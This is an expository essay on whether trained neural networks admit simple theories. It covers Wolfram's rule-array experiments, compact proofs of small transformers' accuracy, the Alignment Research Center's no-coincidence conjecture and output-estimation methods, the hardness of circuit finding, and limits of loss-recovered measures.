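Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, doubts that trained networks generally have a simple theory. He argues that training finds pieces of complicated computation that happen to give the right results, rather than building an orderly mechanism. He expects these computations to be irreducible, and concludes that there may be no general account of how they work. He sees a trade-off between capability and understanding, because a system limited to behaviour that people can understand could not use the full power of computation.

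Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than real networks. One of them, the rule array, is like a cellular automaton except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. Each choice of rule acts roughly like a weight in a network. To train an array, Wolfram's program changes the rule for one random cell at one step, runs the array again, and keeps the change unless the result is worse.

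In one task, an array of Rules 4 and 146 was trained to make the pattern from a single black cell die out after exactly 50 steps. Training succeeded, and different random changes led to different solutions, most of them complicated. Wolfram notes that random changes normally miss a very simple solution. Rule 4 leaves a lone black cell unchanged and Rule 146 turns it white, so the array needs Rule 146 only once, when the cell should disappear.

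He also trained arrays to compute a numerical function, using 50,000 random changes, and to compute logical functions of three inputs. When he built an array for a logical function directly from its formula, he could see how it worked, but it was larger than the trained ones.

These experiments support one part of Wolfram's thesis, that training that keeps whatever works can settle on a tangled solution even when a simple one exists. They provide much weaker support for the claim that the tangled solutions have no compact theory. Wolfram judged their complexity mostly by looking at pictures, and he proved no lower bound on the length of a description. An array that computes a function of three black or white cells has only eight possible inputs, so an eight-line table is a complete theory of what it computes, however confusing its workings look. Strictly, irreducibility doesn't apply to these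 arrays, because each runs for a fixed number of steps.

The training method may matter too. When Wolfram tested every possible change and always made the best one, he found a slow but orderly solution to a task like the 50-step one, though the same method got stuck on the numerical task. Developers train real networks by gradient descent, which also follows the direction of fastest improvement, so results from random changes may not apply to those networks.

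Wolfram expects every irreducible system to contain pockets of reducibility, and he cites the smooth curves of large training runs as an example of regularity. He is unsure whether such regularities will reveal how a network processes information. Nguyen likewise raises the possibility that no succinct description of a network's computation exists, without claiming to have shown it.

### Turning explanations into proofs

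Some small networks do have simple theories. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such an explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) observes that this method assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

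Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network was a one-layer transformer, which takes a weighted average of information about its four inputs. The weights are called attention. The researchers found that increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The network then copies the number with the most attention. If the inputs are 12, 50, 48 and 7, for example, 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48, so the network outputs 50.

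Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the calculation is valid for any weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 networks.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix those inputs. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases, about 262,000. Still shorter proofs use the full explanation, including the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

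| Proof | Operations | Unexplained values | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Use it with further simplifications | 2 million | 8,000 | 61.0% |

The unexplained values are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is right. They correspond to the theory's length, the operations correspond to the computation needed to use it, and the gap between proved and actual accuracy corresponds to its error. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the percentages fall only because the shorter proofs guarantee less. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation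 more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

Unstructured noise was the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The table of attention between numbers has one component about 620 times as large as the next, and this component matches the simple explanation. But the network produces the table by multiplying several matrices, each of which has small leftovers with no known pattern. A proof that bounds these leftovers separately must assume they combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but they could add up to 100. In the attention table, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

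The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* relates this obstacle to the general difficulty of proving that something lacks structure. Mathematicians expect all ten digits to be equally common in π because they know of no reason for any other result, but they can't prove it. The same difficulty may explain why nobody has proved that black and white are equally common in the centre column of Rule 30.

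Later proofs covered other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two different explanations of how these networks work, which sounded convincing but were too incomplete to prove a useful guarantee. Their own more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to test every input.

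*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks turn each number into angles, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. One layer has to double an angle, and earlier researchers had confirmed this only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral, each supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve.

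With this account, the computation needed for a proof grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible values, instead of with the number of pairs. In the most closely studied network, the approximation's actual error was 3% to 5%, but the proof's upper bound on that error was 48% to 70%.

All these tasks have exact mathematical answers that researchers knew in advance, which made the algorithms easier to recognise. Most of what a language model does has no exact mathematical answer.

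### Outrageous coincidences

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that develops theory for AI safety, is looking for a kind of explanation that is easier to establish than a proof. It would let researchers assume a lack of structure by default instead of trying to prove it. The center's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, there ought to be an explanation.

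The centre turned this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. We call a circuit special if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit is extremely unlikely to be special by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). The chance that none does is about

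(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this probability is about 1 in 10^445. But some circuits are special for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, a single program V can check all such reasons in polynomial time. V takes a circuit and a string of advice as input and must meet two conditions.

1. For every special circuit, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
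2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

If V had to reject every circuit that is not special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. Allowing V to accept some circuits that are not special makes the conjecture weaker and more plausible. Even if the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms probably cannot rule out a circuit that is special by luck.

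Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version of the computational no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The estimate of the odds assumes that different inputs give nearly independent outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that wide networks with random weights have this property exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve of inputs.

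A trained network's low loss would also be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random, so the centre expects it to have an explanation. This extrapolates from the conjecture, which covers only circuits.

Training also weakens the idea that a coincidence must have a reason in the network's structure. Someone who tests a million unrelated networks may find one with a one-in-a-million property, and the only explanation is that they searched for it. Wolfram describes training in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a second program that observes the training and builds an explanation as it proceeds. That program could record that the search had selected an unusual network, even if nothing else explained the network's behaviour.

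The centre and Wolfram disagree less than they might seem to. The advice need only be polynomial in length, and the centre accepts that an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would use the explanation, so people would not need to understand it. An explanation that long would not be a simple theory, and its existence would be compatible with Wolfram's claim that there is no story for humans to tell.

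### Estimating averages from the weights

In 2025 the centre adopted the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying these gives a failure rate of 10^−18. Observing a failure directly would take about 10^18 samples.

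An explanation may cover only part of the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. The circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. The explanation needs to include only the fact that only the first ten bits matter. The 49% arises by chance, so the estimating program has to find it by running all 1,024 cases.

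Irreducibility doesn't make the goal impossible. A program that has to match 10,000 samples is allowed to use as much computation as 10,000 runs of the network, so it doesn't need to predict any single run faster than the network does.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running any inputs through it. A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose the neuron calculates 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. If the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would typically take about 10,000 inputs to come within 0.03 of this value.

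The method carries the means, variances and correlations forward from layer to layer. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, statistics that measure the difference. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that for networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, if the target error is small enough, the method can reach it in about 1/n of the time sampling takes. The proof requires each neuron to apply a polynomial, but the method also worked in tests with the neurons described above.

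In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which makes it promising for failures too rare to appear in tests. It predicts only a statistic, as do the forecasts based on elicitation probabilities.

These networks were untrained and their inputs were random noise. A trained network has structure that an estimate must take into account. In 2025, the centre reported only partial progress on trained networks, using two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. It also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, much as a cellular automaton repeats one rule, and they can perform any computation.

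### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a simple theory of a network exists, it may be hard to find. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, here meaning a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. A network with 1,000 neurons has 2^1,000 subsets of neurons, about 10^301, so trying them all is impossible.

In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a better method of searching for circuits could exist. They proved, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, that many versions of the problem are intractable for simple feedforward networks. Many remain intractable even if the network or circuit is small in some respect, or if an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest questions about circuits have efficient algorithms.

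These worst-case results cover even networks whose weights encode a hard puzzle, and trained networks may be easier cases. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of only three neurons can fit a given set of examples. Developers still train networks with billions of weights, because their examples are not the hardest ones and an imperfect fit is good enough.

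However, successful training doesn't imply that the resulting circuits are easy to find. Gradient descent improves a network's predictions, but nobody has shown that it tends to make the network's workings easier to search. Hardness results also leave open whether a simple theory exists. A network could have a short, accurate theory that is quick to use but that nobody can find in a reasonable time, just as repeated squaring modulo N has a shortcut that requires the secret factors of N. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees, so worst-case hardness has not prevented rigorous work on particular networks.

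### How much the explanations account for

Researchers often measure how much an explanation covers by its loss recovered. They replace part of a network's internal activity with a reconstruction based on the explanation and check how much worse the network's predictions become. Let L be the network's normal loss, L₀ its loss when they set that part to zero, and L₁ its loss with the reconstruction. Then

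loss recovered = 1 − (L₁ − L)/(L₀ − L).

If the normal loss is 2.0, zeroing the part raises it to 6.0, and substituting the reconstruction raises it to 2.4, then the loss recovered is 1 − 0.4/4.0, or 90%.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports this measure for a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The explanation came from a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers using one shared list of features, with only a few active at a time. The average loss recovered was above 90% in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

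The study also tested a simpler explanation that kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each piece of text. With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the loss that the full explanation recovered in a middle layer, compared with 63% for a crosscoder trained to reduce interactions between features.

The same study describes how to turn any crosscoder into a compact proof, so researchers would not have to write a new proof for each network. So far the proofs give meaningful bounds for single layers but not for a whole model, because the errors are too large.

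A high score can overstate how well a reconstruction preserves a network's performance. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described the activity at one point in GPT-4 with a list of 16 million features. Their reconstruction recovered about 98% of the loss, but when it replaced the original activity, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation. The score compares the reconstruction with setting the activity to zero, which ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Loss recovered is also an average, so a reconstruction could score well while missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries.

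In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another as it answers a single prompt. They used a different measure, the share of the prompts they tried for which their method gave satisfying insight, and judged that share to be about a quarter. Even when the method succeeded, they wrote, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
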